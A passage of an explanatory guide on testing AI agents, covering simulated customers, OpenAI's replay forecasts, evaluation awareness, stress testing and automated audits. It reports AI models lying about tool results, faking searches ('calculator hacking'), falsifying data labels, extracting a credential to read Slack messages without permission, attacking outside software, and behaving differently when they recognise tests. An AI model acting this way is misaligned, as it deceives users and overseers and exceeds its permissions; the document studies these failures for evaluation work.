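The final database doesn't show every error either. Im cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct. For example, an agent might process a return that the customer never confirmed, which a program can catch by checking the order of messages and tool calls in the log. Somebody also has to check what the agent told the customer, because an agent can issue the right refund but promise that it will arrive tomorrow when it takes ten days. When the checks disagree, a staff member has to read the transcript.

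### How Nubank's simulation compared with real customers

*Screen Before You Serve*, a paper from the digital bank Nubank, gives an unusually full comparison of simulated and real customers. Fourteen of its 16 authors work for Nubank, and the other two work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, the simulator used in the paper. The paper covers an agent that answered questions about card deliveries in Brazil, and a successor that handles a wider range of requests about cards.

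Snowglobe starts from a description of the agent and its tool definitions, and can also use real conversations. It infers what customers might want, varies the simulated conversations by customer need and writing style, and creates a customer for each conversation. When the agent calls a tool, the model that plays the customer also generates the tool's reply, following rules meant to keep it consistent with earlier replies. There is no database behind the replies, so Nubank couldn't compare final database states. It used language models as graders, and had checked its standard set of graders against human judgments.

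For comparison, the team built a simpler simulator from two prompts, one for the customer and one for the tools. The customer prompt told the model that it didn't know internal tool names or policies "beyond what is listed below", but then listed the tool definitions and the product requirements. Marta's brief should not include either.

Alcobaça and colleagues used half of a set of 8,000 real conversations to set up the simulators. The other half contained 1,000 conversations from each of four versions of the card-delivery agent. For each version, they compared the real conversations in four ways with 250 simulated ones.

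Simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. About a quarter of real customers sent a single message, while the median simulated customer sent six. A limit prevented simulated customers from sending more than eight messages, though some real customers did.

The team also used a model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and compared the averages. The simulated conversations were closer to the real ones than conversations on other topics were. This test is easy to pass, and the simpler simulator passed it too.

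The comparison of scores is more useful for choosing between versions. A language model graded every conversation on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card. The average failure scores were:

| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 | 0.379 |
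| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.457 |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 first and version 2 last but swapped the other two, while the simpler simulator ranked the best version last. Snowglobe also exaggerated the difference between the best and worst versions, which was 0.253 in its simulation and 0.140 with real customers. The paper calls the correlation of 0.74 between Snowglobe's scores and the real ones high, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

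Seven domain experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations without knowing which were which. They saw the dialogue but not the tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real conversations and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their confidence averaged about 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so even their correct answers were rather tentative.

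These results support using the simulator to find large differences between versions, but not to predict failure rates. Nubank used it in roughly that way. Before each round, the team stated what a change should improve and how they would judge the result, then ran the old and new versions through the same simulation. Versions that did well became eligible for a live A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old one. The team used the live test to judge small differences.

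The team wanted the new card-management agent to make fewer unnecessary transfers to human staff. The first version made this mistake in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three of the next four versions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and the fifth lowered the rate to 16.0%. Without the simulation, customers might have had to use the three worse versions.

In the live test against the old card-delivery agent, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points. A satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.69 points, a large gain. Because the test compared two different agents, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the simulation and how much the first version of the new agent would have achieved without it.

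The team then tried 29 configurations of models with downloadable weights in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. A batch of 100 took under ten minutes, so running 16,000 one batch at a time would take little more than a day. The team chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, although it failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The team reduced this weakness by changing the prompt before the live test. In that test, the share of real customers who finished without asking for a person rose by another 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly.

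The team also worked faster, taking 4.4 days per version for the new agent compared with 21.2 for the old one. This may be partly because the staff had already built an agent for much the same job. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulator to the agent, and the team had to keep updating the tool definitions, examples and login arrangements so that the two stayed in sync.

Snowglobe simulated the replies of every tool that could change something, so the simulation did not test the bank's own systems, including their delays, what they store and what else a call triggers. If a fault in those systems sent two cards for one request, none of the 16,000 conversations could have shown it.

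## Replaying past conversations with the new model

Nubank's simulated customers wrote about six times as many words as its real ones. A company that already has an agent in use can avoid this problem by replaying what real customers wrote. It doesn't have to invent customers, and each kind of request comes up about as often as it did in recent use.

OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with new models, forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

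### From an old conversation to a forecast

Staff first draw a random sample of customer messages from recent conversations. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. If a customer wrote four times and staff sampled the second message, the new agent will see the first message, the old agent's answer and the second message.

The new agent then writes its answer, with settings and tools as close as possible to the live ones. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one answer per conversation. The customer's real third message was a reaction to the old agent's answer and might make no sense after the new one, so continuing the conversation would require a simulated user. In their early experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

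Next, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the staff's list, because a new model can fail in ways its predecessor never did. For instance, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking.

Staff add any new kinds of misbehaviour to the list, write instructions for an automated grader to detect each kind, and freeze those instructions. The share of replayed answers that the grader flags for each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. If the grader flags 12 of 100,000 answers for promising a refund that the policy forbids, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. Freezing the instructions prevents staff from adjusting the grader after release to make the measured rate match the forecast.

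After release, the same graders label a sample of the new agent's real conversations. Staff can then check whether the audit missed a new kind of failure, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecasts were. This check doesn't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all forbidden promises both before and after release, the forecast would look accurate even though the true rate was twice the forecast.

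### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

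The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, after the release and too late to inform OpenAI's release decision. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until April 21, so the results could not have influenced either set of forecasts.

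Replay was good at predicting whether a harmful-content rate would rise or fall. The team compared it with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, replay got the direction right for 12 (92%) and the usual tests for seven (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model scored perfectly, so the scores gave no direction. Without those three cases, replay's lead is much less impressive, at nine out of ten against seven. Still, the usual tests were not much use for extremist content, since every model passed them even though the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

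The sizes of the forecasts were also fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times across the three models with forecasts, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically have a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Individual categories varied a lot. These are six of the 20 for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
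|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would forecast more accurately than this assumption, but the results didn't support them. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives the most weight to common behaviours, so fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking largely decided the average. The team had at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7,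 and correcting that number alone turned a small average advantage for replay into a small disadvantage.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is partly to be expected, because assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor in the first group and by less in the second. Staff also don't know before release which rates will change that much, so they can't choose to trust replay only for those.

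The better argument for replay is that it can predict a change in behavior, which last year's rates cannot. Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. A team would want to know that before release, even if some of the other warnings turned out to be wrong.

### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The largest error was for calculator hacking. Replay forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2. Chance can't explain this error, because 200,000 replayed conversations would produce about 70 cases at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, and three or four at 1.7.

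A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages from those in past conversations, or because the replay environment differs from the live one. Once the new model has had some conversations with users, staff can separate these causes by replaying it on those too. Their openings come from the right period and contain the model's own earlier answers, so any remaining difference between the replay rate and the real rate comes from the environment.

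Suppose the shop's new agent makes 10 wrong refunds per 100,000 answers when staff replay it on the old agent's conversations. After release, the real rate is 60. Staff then replay the new agent on its own conversations and get 20. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 20/10 = 2 and the test environment for a factor of 60/20 = 3, which multiply to the full error of 6. The two errors can also cancel. If the rates had been 40 in the first replay, 20 in the second and 40 after release, the forecast would have looked perfect even though each factor was off by two.

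When Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. They found that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the inputs account for that much of the error in calculator hacking, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations would have given at most 1.7 × 2.5, or about 4 cases per 100,000. The model was therefore at least eight times as likely to engage in calculator hacking in real use as in a replay of the same conversations.

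The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate the replayed answers and the software that runs the live service. It has since corrected this difference. This is encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its customers will write. But nobody knew about the problem in time to correct the forecast.

Staff can do part of this check before release by replaying the current agent on its own recent conversations. If the agent misbehaves much more or less often in the replay than it did in the original conversations, the environment needs work. The check won't cover a tool that only the new agent uses.

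Recent conversations probably make better inputs than old ones. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release rather than from changes in what users wrote.

### Replaying an agent that uses tools

An agent's answer depends on records that may have changed since the original conversation. If a customer asked on Monday where a parcel was and staff replay the conversation on Friday, the live system may show the parcel as delivered. As in other tests, mocked tools have to replace the live ones, and in a replay they should also return data that matches the date of the original conversation.

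OpenAI worked on this problem with about 120,000 records of its own employees using Codex, its coding agent. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The employees had originally given these tasks to GPT-5.4. In the replay, GPT-5.5 took over as the agent, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' replies with four aids:

| Aid | What the simulator received | What the shop could provide |
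|---|---|---|
| The original run | The earlier tool calls and replies, including failures | The old agent's lookups and their results |
| Files from the time | A copy of the code as it then stood, in which the simulator could run commands | The order database as it stood that day |
| Other past calls | A searchable collection of calls and replies from other conversations | Typical replies from the courier's system |
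| Read-only access | Live network services that it could consult but not change | The current product catalogue |

Like AgentCheck's recordings, the original run becomes less useful once the new agent makes calls that aren't in it. The simulator then needs the other aids.

To measure realism, the team gave another model the shared opening and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four; guessing would give 50%. Each aid also helped on its own. The 49.5% result shows only that one judge, itself based on GPT-5.4, couldn't tell the difference. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulated coding tasks as it had in the real ones, which is more reassuring.

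OpenAI has kept using the method. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged Astra runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A tester might not have thought to use such a routine task as a safety test. Astra's simulated runs passed as real 42.6% of the time, a little less often than in the earlier experiment, but the models and the judge were also different.

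### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations released.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is weak for any single comparison, though it is surprising that two-year-old conversations worked at all.

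*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations had never done it. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also ran the graders without it. The average error in the categories for dishonesty and similar faults rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

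WildChat is less useful for testing agents. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, which covers those six categories and only two others, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. Larger errors are plausible, though, because short chats contain little that resembles an agent's work.

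Public conversations can also be used to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for anything misaligned in the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating difficult test conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave in more dangerous situations, or whether common faults, such as poor judgment about when to refuse, largely determine both sets of scores. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

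### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse because it assumes nobody can get hurt. Either way, its score is no longer good evidence of how it will behave after deployment.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to identify which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. This score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. On *EvalDetectBench*'s own set of transcripts, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

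Conventional tests are often easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those in each group of conventional tests as tests. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called solution.py. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school work. The rate for replayed conversations was 5.1%, so by this measure they looked no more like tests than real conversations did.

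The comparison favoured replay, however, because GPT-5.2 was answering conversations that it had held itself. Normally the earlier answers come from another model, and Li and colleagues found that this affects how realistic a conversation looks. Models from three companies all judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and the difference between model families remained even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. If a team switches to another company's model, its replays may therefore look less natural than OpenAI's did.

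Newer models may also be more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In the replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is imperfect because several models produced it. OpenAI considers the 42.6% from the real-or-simulated test more informative, but that test measures whether another model can spot the simulation, not whether Astra suspects one. Astra and Sol had the same tasks, so the replay does at least show that Astra mentioned being tested more often than Sol.

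Outside testers of Astra had trouble interpreting their results for this reason. In a simulated research task by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

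The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite problem. In its simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognized that the targets were fake, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the results.

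### Does recognition change behaviour?

Experiments give mixed results on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activations to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed their behaviour on safety tasks, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them, although suppressing those features may also have had other effects.

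Other researchers edited models' written reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to open models' reasoning in 2026 and found at most small effects on their answers.

One possible reason for the small effects is that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and used their internal activations to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that it had noticed a test. Whether a model mentioned the test on a given prompt was almost unrelated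 to how test-like the prompt looked in its activations. Deleting the sentence "this is probably a test" may therefore leave the recognition in place.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning contains no detected mention of a test. They trained models to add type hints, a kind of label in computer code, more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, it still added type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers trained this difference in deliberately, the results don't show how common such hidden effects are.

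How a model classifies a test also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model, was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated it as a test of ability rather than a test of safety. An average over both kinds of test could show little effect even though the effect of each kind was large.

Staff therefore can't adjust a test score by a fixed amount to account for the model recognising the test. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When OpenAI discarded such runs from the coding tasks, it still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but Astra may have recognised the test in many of the remaining runs. Replay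 lets staff compare the forecast with real behaviour after release. They can then find out whether a model behaves well only in tests, provided the gap is large enough and the graders can detect the bad behaviour.

### What replay can't forecast

Replay is a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. The zero-failure bound applies to replay as to any other test. Even a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

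This floor is different from the threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000, that Williams and colleagues registered for new kinds of misbehaviour in their audit of about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release. They assumed the audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurred at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten new kinds, the most they allowed for, the chance of missing any would be below 5%. The audit found no new kinds. But the evidence that it would notice one comes from a single example, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which was fairly common and already known to the team.

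Past conversations also can't contain requests for something that didn't exist yet. If the shop's new agent can offer store credit, no customer in the old records will have negotiated over it. Staff could add the new tool to the replay and see whether the agent offers credit when it shouldn't, but this wouldn't show how customers respond to the offer. OpenAI's four models were similar products released within about seven months, so their results don't show how well replay works after a larger change.

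The old agent's answers can hide failures too. For example, if the old agent always asked for the order number in its first reply and the new one often doesn't, a replay that starts from the customer's second message will miss the problem because the conversation already includes the number. Staff can look for this by reporting the results for first messages separately.

Privacy rules also limit which conversations can be replayed. OpenAI used only those from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from software that connects directly to its models. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files. At the shop, this would remove every conversation in which a customer sent a photograph of a damaged coat. Staff would need to test those cases another way, and the forecast would apply only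 to the remaining conversations.

A company releasing its first agent has no past agent conversations to replay. The shop might have records of customers chatting with its clerks, which would at least contain real requests in realistic proportions. But customers may write differently to a machine, and the replayed transcripts would present the clerk's earlier replies as the agent's own, which would be unusual input for the agent. WildChat is an option for a general chat assistant, but it doesn't contain requests specific to this shop, such as returning a coat bought there.

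## Searching for edge cases on purpose

Replay includes rare conditions only about as often as real use does, so it seldom catches a very rare failure. Suppose the shop's agent pays a refund twice only when three things coincide: the order system times out after paying (one conversation in 1,000), the customer then asks again (one in 20 of those), and the order involved a gift card (one in 200). All three coincide in one conversation in four million, so a million random tests would have a 22% chance of including the failure.

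A directed search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. Suppose a timeout leaves the agent without confirmation that a refund went through. The search program can keep the timeout and vary the customer's reply, then keep the reply that came closest to causing a second refund and vary the payment. It might find a case where the agent issues a second refund within a few hundred tests.

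Without the weights that importance sampling keeps, however, the results don't give a failure rate. If 50 of 500 tests produce a double refund, staff know that the fault exists but not how many customers it would affect. For example, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports an 85% hallucination rate using prompts written by models trained to bring out a chosen behaviour. That figure measures how often the search succeeded, and ordinary users would see far fewer invented facts.

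### Looking for the most likely failure

A search that is rewarded only for failures will find far-fetched ones, such as a pedestrian leaping in front of a car at the last moment, when any car would hit them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that uses a simulator and reinforcement learning to look for the most likely path to a failure.

Staff first define the failure, such as a collision. The state is the situation in the simulator at a given moment, including the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. At each step, the search program chooses an action. Here, an action is a disturbance, meaning something in the environment that would otherwise be random, such as the pedestrian's next move or an error in the car's sensors. The car responds with its normal software, which the search program can't change. The simulator then moves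 to the next state, and the process repeats until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out.

The reward has three parts:

- at each step before the end, log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in state s
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without one, −d, where d is how far the run was from a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in a collision, the most likely one gets the highest total. The miss distance d lets the program learn before it has found any collision.

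In a small example with invented numbers, a pedestrian makes three moves. Each move is to walk on (probability 0.9), stop (0.09) or run (0.01). The bonus for a collision is 100, and only two of the 27 possible sequences cause one.

| Moves | Probability | Sum of logs | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk, walk, walk | 0.729 | −0.3 | misses by 3 metres | −3.3 |
| stop, run, run | 0.000009 | −11.6 | collision | 88.4 |
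| walk, stop, run | 0.00081 | −7.1 | collision | 92.9 |

The search should settle on the last sequence, which is 90 times as likely as the other collision. Staff could try all 27 sequences, but 50 moves would give about 7 × 10²³ sequences.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a fuller version of this. Their search program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of position and speed. They multiplied the miss distance by 1,000 so that getting closer to a collision would outweigh the penalty for an unlikely move. In two of their three scenarios, a pedestrian caused the collision, in one case by turning towards the car, so these two results give the car's designers little to fix. In the third, the pedestrian barely changed course, and the car hit them because it ignored anybody who hadn't yet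 stepped off the kerb. This collision had by far the highest plausibility score, −1.7 compared with −62 and −52. The test was easy, though, because the researchers knew their simple driving model had this weakness.

### The search for near-collisions in ACAS X

The method's first major use was on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and instructs them to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of the system for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

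A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, found a near-collision in 18. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

Lee and colleagues also report results from ordinary simulation of a later prototype. In about six million similar encounters, the near-collision rate was 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of the search's 18%. In another set of encounters, the same prototype's rate was 1.9%. None of these figures is a rate per flight, because the simulator had already put the aircraft near each other.

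Most of the 18 cases needed behaviour that is very rare in practice, such as a pilot who manoeuvres hard against the instruction before obeying it. A search of encounters between three aircraft was more useful. In some of those, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb and then the same instruction, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

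The researchers also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, on the same encounters, and rewarded the search for finding ones in which only one system failed. They searched from 2,700 starting situations for each kind of failure, and found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X had and 39 that only TCAS had. The 28 came from ten starting situations, so many were probably variations on the same problem. A shop could use this version of the method to find conversations that its current agent gets wrong but the previous version got right.

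The shop would have trouble estimating the probabilities, however. A pedestrian's acceleration has a fairly simple distribution, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely a customer is to write a particular sentence. The next two methods don't need such an estimate.

### Changing an input that should not change the answer

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, doesn't require staff to know the right answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with a number and its negative, which must have the same square. Staff can check that the two squares match without knowing what the square should be. The rule that links the change in the input to the expected result is called a metamorphic relation.

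Suppose Marta writes to the shop: "I want to return the coat I bought on 3 March. I paid half by gift card." Staff write a second version that reverses the order of the two facts, gives the date as 03/03 and adds that the coat was for a birthday. They run the agent on both versions, starting from identical records, and compare the order databases afterwards. If the agent issues a refund to the gift card in one run and puts the whole refund on the bank card in the other, at least one result is wrong, and staff can tell without working out the correct split. A program can apply the same changes to thousands of other messages.

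One mismatch between two versions of a message isn't enough evidence that the wording matters, because an agent can give different results for identical messages. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs of the same task with working tools ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Staff should therefore run each version several times. If the agent splits Marta's refund correctly in 18 of 20 runs with the first version and 9 of 20 with the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

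The changes can also alter the meaning by accident. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tried 36 relations on three older models in about 560,000 tests, mostly on tasks with short texts. On average, 18% of tests broke the relation. The researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand, and about 60% were real faults. At those rates, 1,000 tests would produce about 180 violations, of which about 108 would be real faults. The method also caught 11% of the failures that tests with known answers had missed.

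*ReliabilityBench* tests agents by comparing final states, as in Marta's case. Their success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the researchers reworded requests, added irrelevant details and had users correct themselves halfway. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current ones.

An agent that makes the same mistake every time passes all of these tests. Staff can catch some of these mistakes by making changes that should alter the result. If they move Marta's purchase date outside the return window and the agent still pays, it probably isn't checking the date.

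### Breaking a tool at the worst moment

Staff can search for edge cases by injecting faults at the point in a task where they will do the most damage. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the usual reason for causing faults deliberately, which is that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

Suppose a return involves three tool calls that change something: approving the return, issuing the refund and booking the courier. Each call can fail before it takes effect, or take effect without the confirmation arriving. That makes six possible faults, and staff can trigger each one ten times in 60 tests. If one confirmation in 10,000 gets lost, 60 ordinary conversations would have less than a 2% chance of including a lost confirmation.

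The important case is again the refund that goes through without a confirmation. Telling the agent never to retry doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that assumes the refund worked will sometimes tell a customer to expect money that isn't coming.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected faults of this kind into software that carries out an agent's tool calls. Simple versions of the software repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a duplicate request, while the full version repeated none. One of its safeguards gives each action an identifier, so the receiving system can recognise and ignore a second request for the same action. But the identifier alone doesn't show the agent whether the action went through. When Xu removed the step that checks with the receiving system after a crash, no actions were repeated, but the outcome was left unresolved in all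 100 trials where the crash came just after the action. In Marta's case, she would get only one refund, but the agent couldn't tell her whether it had been issued.

The full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Xu also used recorded model responses, so the results apply to the software around a model and don't show how a live model reacts when a tool stops responding.

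The search should also include quiet faults, like the partial data in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault. Prompting them to check each result made no difference.

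### One model auditing another

Language models can also write the scenarios. In an automated audit, an auditor model makes up a situation, plays the user and invents the tools' replies. The model under test responds, and a judge model grades the transcript. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way.

Petri starts from short written instructions. For the shop, one might be: "Play a customer who wants a refund for a gift, has no order number and gets increasingly upset. See whether the agent says it has done something it hasn't." The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another reply, so it can follow a promising line of questioning much as a human tester would.

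Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors, which each ran 181 scenarios on every model, and three judges, which scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts per model. The scores are useful for comparing models but not as failure rates, because they depend on how many scenarios invite each kind of misbehaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Suppose 20 of the 181 scenarios tempt a model to lie, and it lies in half of them. Its lying rate is 10 in 181, or 5.5%. If somebody adds 20 more scenarios like those, the rate rises to 10% although the model hasn't changed.

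Anthropic also tried to make the scenarios more realistic by rewriting them and having a classifier reject implausible moves by the auditor. With both changes, signs that its own models had recognised a test fell by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them, so a low score can mean that the model missed the opportunity.

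*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. The tool analyses a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios, runs them and grades the results. To test it, the researchers gave models ten quirks, such as excessive flattery, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the originals. It missed self-promotion because the original model promoted itself about as much. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

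Bloom's rates depend heavily on the auditor, though. One quirk made a model peppier as a conversation went on. The altered model scored about six points higher than the original on a ten-point scale with Claude Opus 4.1 as the auditor, but only about one point higher with GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues also warn that Bloom is less suited to checking whether a task was completed correctly, so the shop would still need its database checks.

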